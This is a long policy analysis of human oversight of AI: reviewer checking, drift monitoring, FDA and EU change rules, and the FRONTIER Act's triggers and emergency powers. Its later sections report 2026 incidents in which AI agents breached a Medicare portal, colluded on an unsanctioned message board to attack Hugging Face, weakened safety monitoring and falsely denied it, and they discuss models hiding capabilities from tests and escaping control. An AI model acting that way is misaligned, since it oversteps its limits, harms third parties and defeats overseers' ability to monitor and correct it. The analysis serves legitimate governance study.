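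Overseers do best when they have information that the system lacks. This probably explains why adding a person helped in the experiments where people were already better than the AI. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people using a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot alone and people working without it, and concluded that the participants' own knowledge had probably contributed to the result. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff overrode many errors made by a program that scores the risk to children, a case that Green acknowledges as an exception. The staff who screened calls had the caller's report as well as the score, so they could check one against the other.

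Overseers also benefit from forming an opinion before they see the system's answer. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which users who did this relied on AI more appropriately and made more accurate decisions. A radiologist could read the scan before seeing the tool's marks, though the hospital would then save less time than it hoped.

Employers can make time for this by asking people to check less. Faas and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades and the kinds of answer the AI was likely to misjudge. The researchers recorded what participants thought of these methods but not how many errors they caught. But the preference fits the behaviour of Anthropic's users, who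 approve individual commands with little scrutiny and often reject a plan.

Practice with feedback seems to help too. After their first three tasks, the participants who supervised the coding agent saw which of their solutions had failed. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before the feedback and 51% afterwards. They made extra checks about as often as before, but chose more useful ones and understood the results better. Some of the gain may have come from growing used to the tasks, or from suspecting a trap. An employer could provide similar feedback by planting errors among real cases. It should also plant some unusual but correct outputs, or it will reward reviewers for overriding everything that looks odd.

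Bainbridge recommended letting operators run the process by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Designers should also make automatic systems fail obviously, because a machine that compensates for a growing fault can hide the fault until nobody can control it. None of this helps when a failure is over within seconds. For those cases Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge thought they shouldn't build the plant.

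## Whether control survives when the system keeps changing

A reviewer's knowledge of where a system tends to fail applies to one version of it under one set of conditions. A regulator's approval has the same limit, because it is based on tests of a particular model on particular data.

### How a system changes after approval

Drift takes two forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when a hospital's new scanners produce grainier images than those in the developer's tests. In concept drift, the inputs look the same but the right answer changes. If an employer moves to remote work, it receives the same kinds of CVs, but some applicants who would have done well in an office will now do badly. In both cases, nobody decided to change the tool, so there was no obvious occasion to retest it.

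Planned retraining lets the developer compare the new version with the old one before releasing it, but the comparison may still miss problems. For example, a model retrained on recent scans could improve on average but get worse for children if the new data include few of them.

A supplier's update is harder to notice. If the CV-ranking program runs on another firm's language model and that firm replaces the model, the rankings can change even though the hiring company hasn't edited its own code. Unless its contract requires notice, the company might learn of the change from a customer's question.

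An agent can behave in new ways without any of this happening. An agent asked to settle a disputed invoice may look in a spreadsheet one day and email the supplier the next because the spreadsheet is missing. There is no new version to approve, so control has to come from limits on what the agent may do.

### Change plans approved in advance

A manufacturer normally needs fresh authorisation from the FDA before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a "predetermined change control plan", it can get specified future changes authorised along with the device itself. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out the FDA's current advice on them.

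A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the performance that the modified device should reach.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol will deal with the risks.

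In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The retrained version's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, must stay within a set margin of the original's. The agency leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the permitted margin is two percentage points. The retrained version gives far fewer false alarms and detects 89.5% of emergencies, and even the low end of the margin of error is above 88%. The manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again, provided it followed the protocol. It also updates the labelling, tells users and records the change.

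Now suppose the retrained model can predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The manufacturer needs to make a new submission, even if the model is as accurate as before at its original task. The plan included no method for testing predictions, and a doctor might treat a patient who still looks well because of such a warning.

A manufacturer can also depart from its plan by changing the test. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it has to make a new submission. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can then seek to seize it or get a court order.

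The monitor's manufacturer has to compare each new version with the original device. If it could compare each version with the previous one instead, and lose up to one percentage point of sensitivity each time, ten acceptable updates could take sensitivity from 90% to 80%. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a similar requirement for a real device, Fibresolve, a tool for diagnosing a disease that scars the lungs. When its developer updated it under a change plan, Fibresolve had to meet its original targets for sensitivity and specificity. The plan also required comparing the new version with the previous one for subgroups of patients.

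One weakness of change plans as a means of control is that they permit a manufacturer to make changes but don't require it to. A company with an approved retraining plan can leave a drifting model in use without retraining it, and the FDA doesn't treat this as a breach.

The other weakness is that a manufacturer may use a language model as a "judge" to choose between possible updates, and the same judge could then evaluate the update it chose. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no thresholds for validating such judges, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update a judge selects. This seems right, because a judge that misses a fault when choosing an update will probably miss it again when evaluating it.

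### Few plans and little monitoring

Most manufacturers don't use change plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. There doesn't seem to be a comparable published count for 2025 or 2026. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) puts the total number of authorised AI devices at over 1,500 by June 2026, and reports that manufacturers generally lock their models once they are on the market.

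Locking a model prevents bad updates but not drift. The FDA's adverse event database isn't designed to detect drift, because it collects reports of individual incidents, and a gradual decline isn't a reportable event. Babic and colleagues, as cited by Afdideh and colleagues, studied 943 reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and found this kind of surveillance insufficient. If the head-scan tool began to miss 4% of bleeds instead of 2%, the hospital might report a few of the misses, but each would look like an ordinary mistake.

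The FDA has begun to address this. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that the agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses plans for detecting drift after release. In its guidance on change plans, the FDA asks manufacturers whether they have a plan to monitor real-world performance and, if not, why they don't need one. But neither document is binding. Afdideh and colleagues also note that American and European rules don't specify which measurements and thresholds should lead to an update or a return to an earlier version.

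### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after such a change, even if the same customer keeps using the system. The Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example.

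The Act makes an exception much like the FDA's for systems that keep learning after release. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance, assessed it in the original conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

Suppose the hiring company wants its program to learn from employers' decisions. Its documentation could state which data the program may learn from, which tests each new version must pass and how much any group's scores may change. Or it could state only that the program will adapt to improve its performance, which would allow almost any change. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be.

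The vagueness of the description matters more in Europe, where a company that sells hiring software assesses its own product and so can also approve its own list of future changes. FDA staff, by contrast, review a manufacturer's plan before it takes effect.

A supplier's new language model would probably require a fresh assessment if the hiring company hadn't planned for it and the change affected compliance, but the company has to notice the change first. The rule on modification doesn't cover drift, because the system itself hasn't changed. Only the duties to monitor the system after release apply to drift, and for hiring software those don't begin until December 2027.

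European manufacturers of medical devices must also meet separate device rules. In December 2025, the Commission proposed adding change plans to these rules. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, welcome the idea because the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell a model that never changes. But they argue that such a plan can cover only changes the manufacturer can anticipate. That leaves out a diagnostic model that learns continuously from new patients, or an agent that consults a medical database whose contents keep changing. The American rule has the same limit. Its change plans do not give general permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model swaps, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

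### How long a decline can go unnoticed

Since neither rule catches drift, much depends on how quickly monitoring does. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and its error rate rises from 2% to 4%. Staff check a random sample of decisions, and each check reveals the right answer. They want an alarm that goes off by mistake in only 5% of batches when nothing has changed, and that has a 90% chance of going off when errors have doubled. If p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one, the number of cases they must check is roughly

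n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]².

The constants 1.645 and 1.282 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 90%. For a rise from 2% to 4%, the formula gives about 580 cases. The staff would expect about 12 errors among them at the old rate and about 23 at the new one. They should raise the alarm at 18 or more.

If they check 1% of decisions, or ten a day, they need 58 days, during which the system makes 20 extra errors a day, or about 1,160 in total. If they check 10%, they need about six days and the system makes about 120 extra errors. The table also lists two less obvious kinds of decline.

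| Change in the error rate | Cases to check | With 1% checked | With 10% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 4% | 580 | 58 days, 1,160 extra errors | 6 days, 120 extra errors |
| From 2% to 3% | 2,000 | 200 days, 2,000 extra errors | 20 days, 200 extra errors |
| From 2% to 4%, but only for one person in ten | 580 from that group | 580 days, 1,160 extra errors | 58 days, 120 extra errors |

The smaller decline does more damage before anyone notices, because it is much harder to distinguish from chance. If staff check 1% of decisions at random, a decline that affects one group can go unnoticed for more than a year and a half. They would find it sooner by checking more cases from small groups.

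More checking also means more false alarms. Staff who complete a batch every six days will complete about 63 a year. With a 5% false-alarm rate, they can expect about three false alarms a year, each of which may interrupt a system that is working well. Reducing the rate to 1% would require about 830 cases per batch.

These figures assume that the checkers are always right, which the experiments on human reviewers make hard to believe. If checkers notice only half of the errors, the error rate they observe rises from 1% to 2%, and they need about 1,180 cases to detect the rise, which takes twice as long.

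### When the right answer comes late or never

A bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower will repay. If the outcomes in the example took 90 days to arrive, the alarm would come 90 days later and the system would make another 1,800 extra errors. By then the bank might have replaced the model and be measuring the performance of a version it no longer used.

An employer can find some wrongly rejected applicants by interviewing a small random sample of those the program ranked low, without telling the interviewers the applicants' scores. This takes interviewers' time, but there are few other ways to find these mistakes. Similarly, a hospital can ask a second radiologist to read some of the scans that the tool marked as clear, although two radiologists may miss the same bleed.

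Staff can monitor a system's inputs even when nobody can check its answers. Afdideh and colleagues tested this with patient records from two American hospitals. Their software used 34 measurements to compare batches of patients with a reference group from one of the hospitals. With batches of at least 500 patients, it flagged every batch from the other hospital and raised no false alarms about batches from the reference hospital. It was less reliable with batches of 25.

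Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects only covariate shift. An alarm means that the patients have changed, which may or may not make the model less accurate. Concept drift may also make the model worse without triggering an alarm. Monitoring the inputs is therefore most useful for deciding when to check the outputs more.

### Keeping a way back

Once staff know something has gone wrong, they need to find out what changed. For that they need a record of which version of the system made each decision, including the version of any supplier's model and the settings and instructions in use at the time. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will show version information to users and how they will track harmful events for different updates. Without these records, a hospital that sees a rise in missed bleeds can't easily tell whether a bad update or drift caused it.

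Limiting what may change shortens the search. For example, a company can allow retraining on new scans but prohibit changes to the alarm threshold, or it can require its supplier to keep the old model available until the company has tested the new one. Suppliers eventually retire old models, so this gives the company more time to test but doesn't remove the need to.

A company can also limit the damage from an update by releasing it in stages. Suppose it sends 5% of the 1,000 daily decisions to the new version and has staff check all 50. If the update has doubled the error rate, staff will have checked the necessary 580 cases in about 12 days, and the update will have caused about 12 extra errors. If the company had released the update to everyone and checked 1% of decisions, there would have been 1,160 extra errors by the time staff had checked as many cases. The company could avoid these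 errors altogether by running the new version alongside the old one without acting on the new version's answers.

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, works well after a bad update but not after drift, because the earlier version faces the same changed conditions. Afdideh and colleagues simulated a case where rollback might not help. Their governance software evaluates each retrained model and separately checks the one already in use. When they fed it badly corrupted data, it rejected the new model, which detected only 43% of sepsis cases, and also raised an alarm about the one in use. A hospital in that position would have no version it could trust. The researchers engineered this case to test the software's logic, so it doesn't indicate how often hospitals would face the problem.

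The organisation would then need a fallback way to do the work without the system. For the head-scan tool, radiologists could go back to reading scans in order of arrival, with obvious emergencies first. The fallback also has to cope with the volume of work. If staff can make 100 decisions a day and the system was making 1,000, the backlog grows by 900 a day. The organisation should therefore decide in advance which cases can wait.

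Staff also lose skills they don't use, as Bainbridge warned, so an organisation should test its fallback before it needs it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's broad duties into specific checks, including whether a person can take over after a failure, whether spare components keep the system running and whether engineers have deliberately caused faults to see what happens. Gaube and colleagues add that someone who takes over must already understand the situation. A radiologist who spends an hour finding out which scans are urgent loses much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

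### Deciding before an agent acts

An organisation can roll back an agent's software but can't unsend its emails. Baum and colleagues argued in September 2026 that people should therefore make more of their decisions before an agent acts. In this "anticipatory oversight", the person the agent works for writes down four things, and revises them after inspecting what the agent did:

- what the agent is for;
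- which actions, tools, data and contacts it may use;
- which values and commitments should guide it when the rules don't settle a case;
- when it must stop and hand over to a person.

Baum and colleagues' best argument is that some harms appear only in a pattern of decisions. The research leader's correspondence agent declines meetings, each time for a good reason, such as a full diary or a minor topic. Over a week, most of the refusals go to students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The leader could approve each refusal without noticing this. She can prevent the pattern only by telling the agent beforehand that supervising students matters, or correct it by reviewing the whole week's record.

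Anticipatory oversight depends on people foreseeing what matters, which is its main weakness. The leader may write a careful rule about confidential documents and forget the students, because she had always made room for them without thinking. Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can list everything in advance, so they rely on repeated revision. That works when the first mistake is small, such as a student missing a meeting that can be rescheduled, but revising a rule can't undo the harm if a rival has already read an unpublished manuscript.

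Telling the agent to stop in unusual cases helps only if it recognises them. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Kilov and colleagues in which language models did well on tidy ethical examples but struggled to pick out the morally relevant facts in messy ones. Newer models may be better at this, but a person who relies on it is again trusting the system to report its own uncertainty.

Baum and colleagues also concede that written instructions and scheduled inspections could become a ritual that creates an illusion of control. Luck also matters, since two equally careful people may write different rules and only one may cover the case that arises. They hold that the person in charge must answer for the harm either way, because she had the chance to take precautions. Answering means explaining and justifying what she did, and she may not deserve blame. If the agent ignored a clear rule, its provider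 has to answer. This ensures that the student has someone to complain to, but it doesn't help the leader foresee problems.

Limiting the types of action an agent can take reduces how much she has to foresee. If the agent can't send any file outside the university without her approval, it won't leak the manuscript, even in a situation she didn't anticipate. She will also have to approve some harmless files. Software outside the agent should enforce the limit, because an agent can misread or ignore an instruction. For high-risk agents, Baum and colleagues would go further and postpone deployment until the technology can make an agent follow its instructions and let people inspect and revise them.

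## What should trigger intervention, and what the regulator may then do

Baum and colleagues would hold back a high-risk agent before it has done anything wrong, while Thierer would generally wait until it has. A middle course is to let a system run freely until a defined trigger occurs, then respond more strongly as the danger grows. Lawmakers who choose this course must decide which events count as triggers and what a regulator may do after each.

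### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, 1992) sets out the best-known scheme for graded enforcement, which arranges a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion is at the base, where most cases should end. Above it come warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the firm's licence and permanent loss of the licence. The regulator normally starts at the bottom, moves up if the firm resists and comes back down once it cooperates.

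Persuasion takes few resources, and a willing firm may stop sharing information if the regulator treats it like a criminal. But persuasion will work on a reluctant firm only if the firm expects something worse to follow. Intermediate penalties matter because a firm may not believe that a regulator would take away its licence over a missing test report. In June 2026 the American government had few options for AI models between voluntary testing and export controls.

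The pyramid responds mainly to how a firm behaves rather than how dangerous its product is. A fully cooperative developer may have an agent running uncontrolled on other people's computers that somebody has to stop within the hour. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black objected in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that a regulator facing a possible catastrophe may have to skip the pyramid's lower levels.

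*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes basing intervention on the level of danger instead. American agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as they already do for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would still need a way to decide how much danger justifies stopping a system.

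### When a halt is worth its cost

Suppose a halt costs *C*, the harm it would avert is *H*, and the chance of that harm without a halt is *p*. Halting costs *C* for certain, while carrying on costs p × H on average. The regulator should therefore halt the system when

p > C ÷ H.

If a halt costs $10 million and would avert a harm of $1 billion, the threshold probability of harm is 1%. If the halt has only an even chance of working, the threshold doubles to 2%. Milder measures have lower thresholds because they cost less. An investigation that costs $1 million and has an even chance of preventing the harm is worth ordering at 0.2%. This is a second justification for the pyramid, since weak evidence can be enough to justify a cheap response.

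As Shavell's model implies, a company with limited assets has a higher threshold for stopping than the public does. If the disaster could cost it at most $100 million, it will stop voluntarily only when the chance of disaster exceeds 10%.

Nobody can measure *p* precisely for a disaster that has never happened. Suppose half of a regulator's advisers put it at 0.1% and half at 4%. If the regulator trusts both groups equally, the average is about 2%, and the regulator should halt the system even though half of its advisers think the danger is negligible. If the regulator gives the worried advisers only a fifth of the weight, the average drops to about 0.9%, and the regulator should let the system run. Disagreement among experts therefore does not by itself justify waiting, but the decision may depend on which experts the regulator believes.

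False alarms make it harder to decide when to intervene. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 situations would end in the billion-dollar harm, and that a test catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless situations, or about 500. Only 1.8% of the flagged situations are dangerous, but that is still above the threshold, so the regulator should halt all of them. If the test wrongly flags 10% of the harmless situations, the share falls to 0.9%, which is below the threshold, and halting them all does more harm than good.

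| Policy | Cost of halting | Harm averted | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt all 509 flagged systems (5% false alarms) | $5.1 billion | $9 billion | Gain of $3.9 billion |
| Halt all 1,008 flagged systems (10% false alarms) | $10.1 billion | $9 billion | Loss of $1.1 billion |
| Pause the 509 briefly for $1 million each, then halt the 33 that fail a second test | $0.8 billion | $8.1 billion | Gain of $7.3 billion |

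The last policy does best because it reserves the expensive response for cases that both tests flag. The calculation assumes that the second test is as accurate as the first and makes different mistakes, which may not be true if the same people run both tests.

Even the first policy would be hard to sustain, because about 56 of every 57 halts would turn out to have been unnecessary and nobody could identify the disasters that the others had prevented. A regulator might well stop halting systems before the policy had done more good than harm.

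### Five possible triggers

Actual harm is the easiest trigger to prove, but it comes last. If one in 200 losses of control ends in serious harm, a regulator that waits for serious harm will on average fail to act on 199 earlier warnings.

Using near misses as a trigger would let the regulator act on those warnings. But often only the developer knows about them, and a developer that expects a fine for each near miss has a reason to look less carefully. American aviation makes reporting safer by usually letting pilots avoid a penalty if they promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential system run by NASA.

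A capability threshold can apply before any incident occurs. The simplest threshold is based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but has become a weaker guide to what a model can do, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argued. A July 2026 bill published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would instead cover models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. This definition is closer to the real danger but easier to dispute, because what a model could be modified to do depends on who modifies it. A dangerous capability is usually a better reason to demand tests and safeguards than to halt a model, because the capability can also be useful. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair them.

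A failed audit can expose a weakness before it causes an incident. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, points out that the framework's audits and severe-risk evaluations depend on methods that don't exist yet. The regulator would also have to look at why the company failed, because a late document might warrant a letter, while a shutdown procedure that doesn't work might justify restricting the model.

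A model that deceives its developer undermines the evidence for every other trigger, for example by hiding a capability during a test or leaving misleading records for an auditor. Deception therefore justifies a strong response even if nobody has been hurt. But it is hard to establish, because a model that gives a false account of its actions may be mistaken. Developers that look hardest for deception will find the most, so penalizing them for finding it would discourage them from looking.

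### The FRONTIER Act from release to shutdown

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the most detailed American attempt to connect triggers with responses. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with four cosponsors. It divides developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
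|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Report on each new model at release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Publish a safety framework; have an annual audit; register |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed verification body |

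A company in the top tier would first have to publish a framework that explains which capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The company would write the framework, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements.

An outside auditor then checks each year whether the company follows its framework. The licensed verification body, also outside the company, checks whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, and reports at least every six months. Its standard is that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The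 incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

If the verification body recommends repairs, the company has 14 days to explain what it will do. The body then has seven days to say whether the plan is enough. The body is immune from most lawsuits over a disaster, but it can lose its licence if a model it verified proves unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and the company ignored its advice. This gives it a reason to report its doubts. The company can be fined up to $1 million a day for each breach of its reporting or verification duties.

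Suppose one of the company's agents escapes from a test network on a Monday, and by that afternoon the staff have good reason to believe it has. The company must tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours, by Thursday afternoon. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must also tell the police or another law enforcement agency within 24 hours. These duties apply even if nobody has been harmed. Critical safety incidents include loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception reveals a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

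The verification body has a separate 72-hour deadline. If it concludes that the model's safeguards fall short in a way that creates an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

The first step is a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem before the order is issued, unless the danger is too urgent. The company has ten days to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. If the company and the Secretary use all their time, five days remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days,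 and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding on current facts. Anyone bound by an order who violates it can be fined up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can lead to ten years in prison.

This sequence resembles the brief pause and second test in the table of halting policies. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to weigh the downsides of an emergency order against the harm it would prevent. It also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which describes when the risk exists, not when the harm would happen, so a model could meet the definition for years. The Secretary could interpret this definition broadly to halt a model, but could also ignore a referral, because the bill doesn't require an order.

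Coverage has two gaps. Only the largest developers have a verification body that must warn the Secretary, so early warning about a smaller developer depends mostly on its own reports. The Under Secretary can raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so if better methods produce dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law to cover them.

In September, LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On September 17, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor.

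### The revised bill and its rivals

Targeted News Service reports that Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow. According to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the main changes would create an Office of AI Security, widen incident reporting on deception and critical infrastructure, guarantee verification bodies a place inside the companies, and introduce civil penalties for near misses. Penalties for hiding a near miss would support the reporting system, but penalties for having one would give companies a reason not to report it.

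Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the rival SAFE AI Act on the same day. The announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), says the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would provide for civil penalties and emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". States could adopt stronger rules. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so it isn't yet clear how they would define such a danger.

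Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a legal duty for developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decision in federal court. Unlike licensing, this would put the burden on the government to object. It would also go well beyond the June order, which set up voluntary reviews. The administration had reportedly considered making those reviews mandatory but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

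As of mid-September the negotiators had published no text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. That month a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to the Senate, citing the summer's incidents with AI agents. It asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, and for states to keep the right to set stricter rules.

Two other House bills each address part of this. A bipartisan bill sponsored by Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). A Republican bill would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, breaches and safety incidents (Office of Congressman Nathaniel Moran's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*). In a statement reproduced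 by Capitol Releases, Trahan has urged Congress to act "before the next major incident". As of late November, none of these proposals had become law.

### California and New York

Some states already have laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but neither lets officials halt a model.

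The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the two laws with an early draft of the federal bill. California generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. California's penalties reach $1 million per violation, and New York's can reach $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, SB 315, which adds independent audits.

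The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. Under the state laws, a loss of control generally counts only if it causes harm, such as death or injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so it would reveal many more near misses. The state laws do cover a model deceiving its developer. The early federal draft left this out, but the July bill includes it.

The July bill would stop states from requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Companies would have one reporting system to follow, but if the federal regulator were weak, no state regulator could back it up. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal requirements. Trahan's November update would set a federal floor for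 state laws, which suggests states would keep more of their power.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' emphasis on disclosure as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure gives regulators evidence they could later use to design better triggers. On November 18, California's government went further and recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing, and powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to limit how far AI systems may improve themselves. The governor-elect has promised to work on these recommendations with the legislature from January, according to the Bureau of AI.

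### The triggers and the 2026 agent incidents

According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026, most of them from May or June. These cases allow a rough test of the triggers.

In June, one of the company's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age reported that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, at least two months later. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The FRONTIER Act would give a developer three days to report a loss of control to the US government, once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. The bill doesn't generally require a developer to tell the victim or a foreign government, and in this case the Australian government was both.

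The July attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was supposed to have isolated from one another. METR found in its August investigation that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The public first heard about the attack from Hugging Face, five days before OpenAI published its account. If someone had been watching for contact between the agents, the message board might have been the earliest useful trigger for intervention.

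OpenAI might not have had to report either breach as a loss of control under California's definition, because neither is known to have killed or injured anyone. Both would probably qualify under the FRONTIER Act. An emergency order would have been harder to justify, since the known harm was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could have argued that agents capable of these breaches might soon do something much worse, but a company could reasonably dispute that.

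The remaining triggers would have helped less. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in July, so a capability threshold could have required stricter isolation for the test. An annual audit would have helped only if it had taken place shortly beforehand and examined the test network.

Deception was the trigger in a later disclosure. On October 20, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The FRONTIER Act would count such conduct as deception only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the developer would make the first judgment. It would make more sense to set a lower bar for reports, which take little effort, and keep the higher one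 for shutdown orders.

### Emergency powers

Critics of emergency powers can point to how much the FRONTIER Act would leave to one political appointee, the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security and could issue an order even if the Under Secretary disagreed. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final order followed. The Secretary could therefore halt a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without the company ever getting an ordinary court hearing. A halt could also help the company's rivals, so an official might use the power to reward one firm or punish another.

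Halting a model by honest mistake would also do harm. Hospitals and businesses that rely on the model would lose access to it, and researchers might lose a tool they use to find security flaws. These losses belong in *C* in the halting calculation, and they could make *C* far larger than the developer's lost revenue.

The bill contains some protection against misuse. The Secretary must inform Congress of any order within three days, publish final orders, and lift an order once the danger has passed. The Secretary may issue a second provisional order against the same activity only if the facts are materially different. The bill would also make these orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use other powers, such as June's export controls, for this purpose, though they might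 still use them by giving a different reason.

The case for emergency powers is that delay can allow more harm, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on one. The second crash came less than five months after the first, and the agency grounded the aircraft three days later. An AI agent can act much faster than a fault spreads through a fleet of aircraft, so a regulator that had to win a court case first might act too late to prevent the damage.

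A temporary order without prior court approval seems justified when the possible harm is this large, but a company should be able to ask a judge to review it within days. The judge could let the halt continue during the review, so the review wouldn't delay the response. The bill would also be safer if the Secretary had to give at least rough estimates of the chance of harm and the cost of the halt, because Congress and the courts could then check the reasoning.

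An order cannot recall model weights that people have already downloaded, so the regulator's power is much weaker after an open release. For models that a company still controls, the Bureau of AI recommends finding out in advance who can shut the system down, how long that takes and what else would stop working, and then running a drill.
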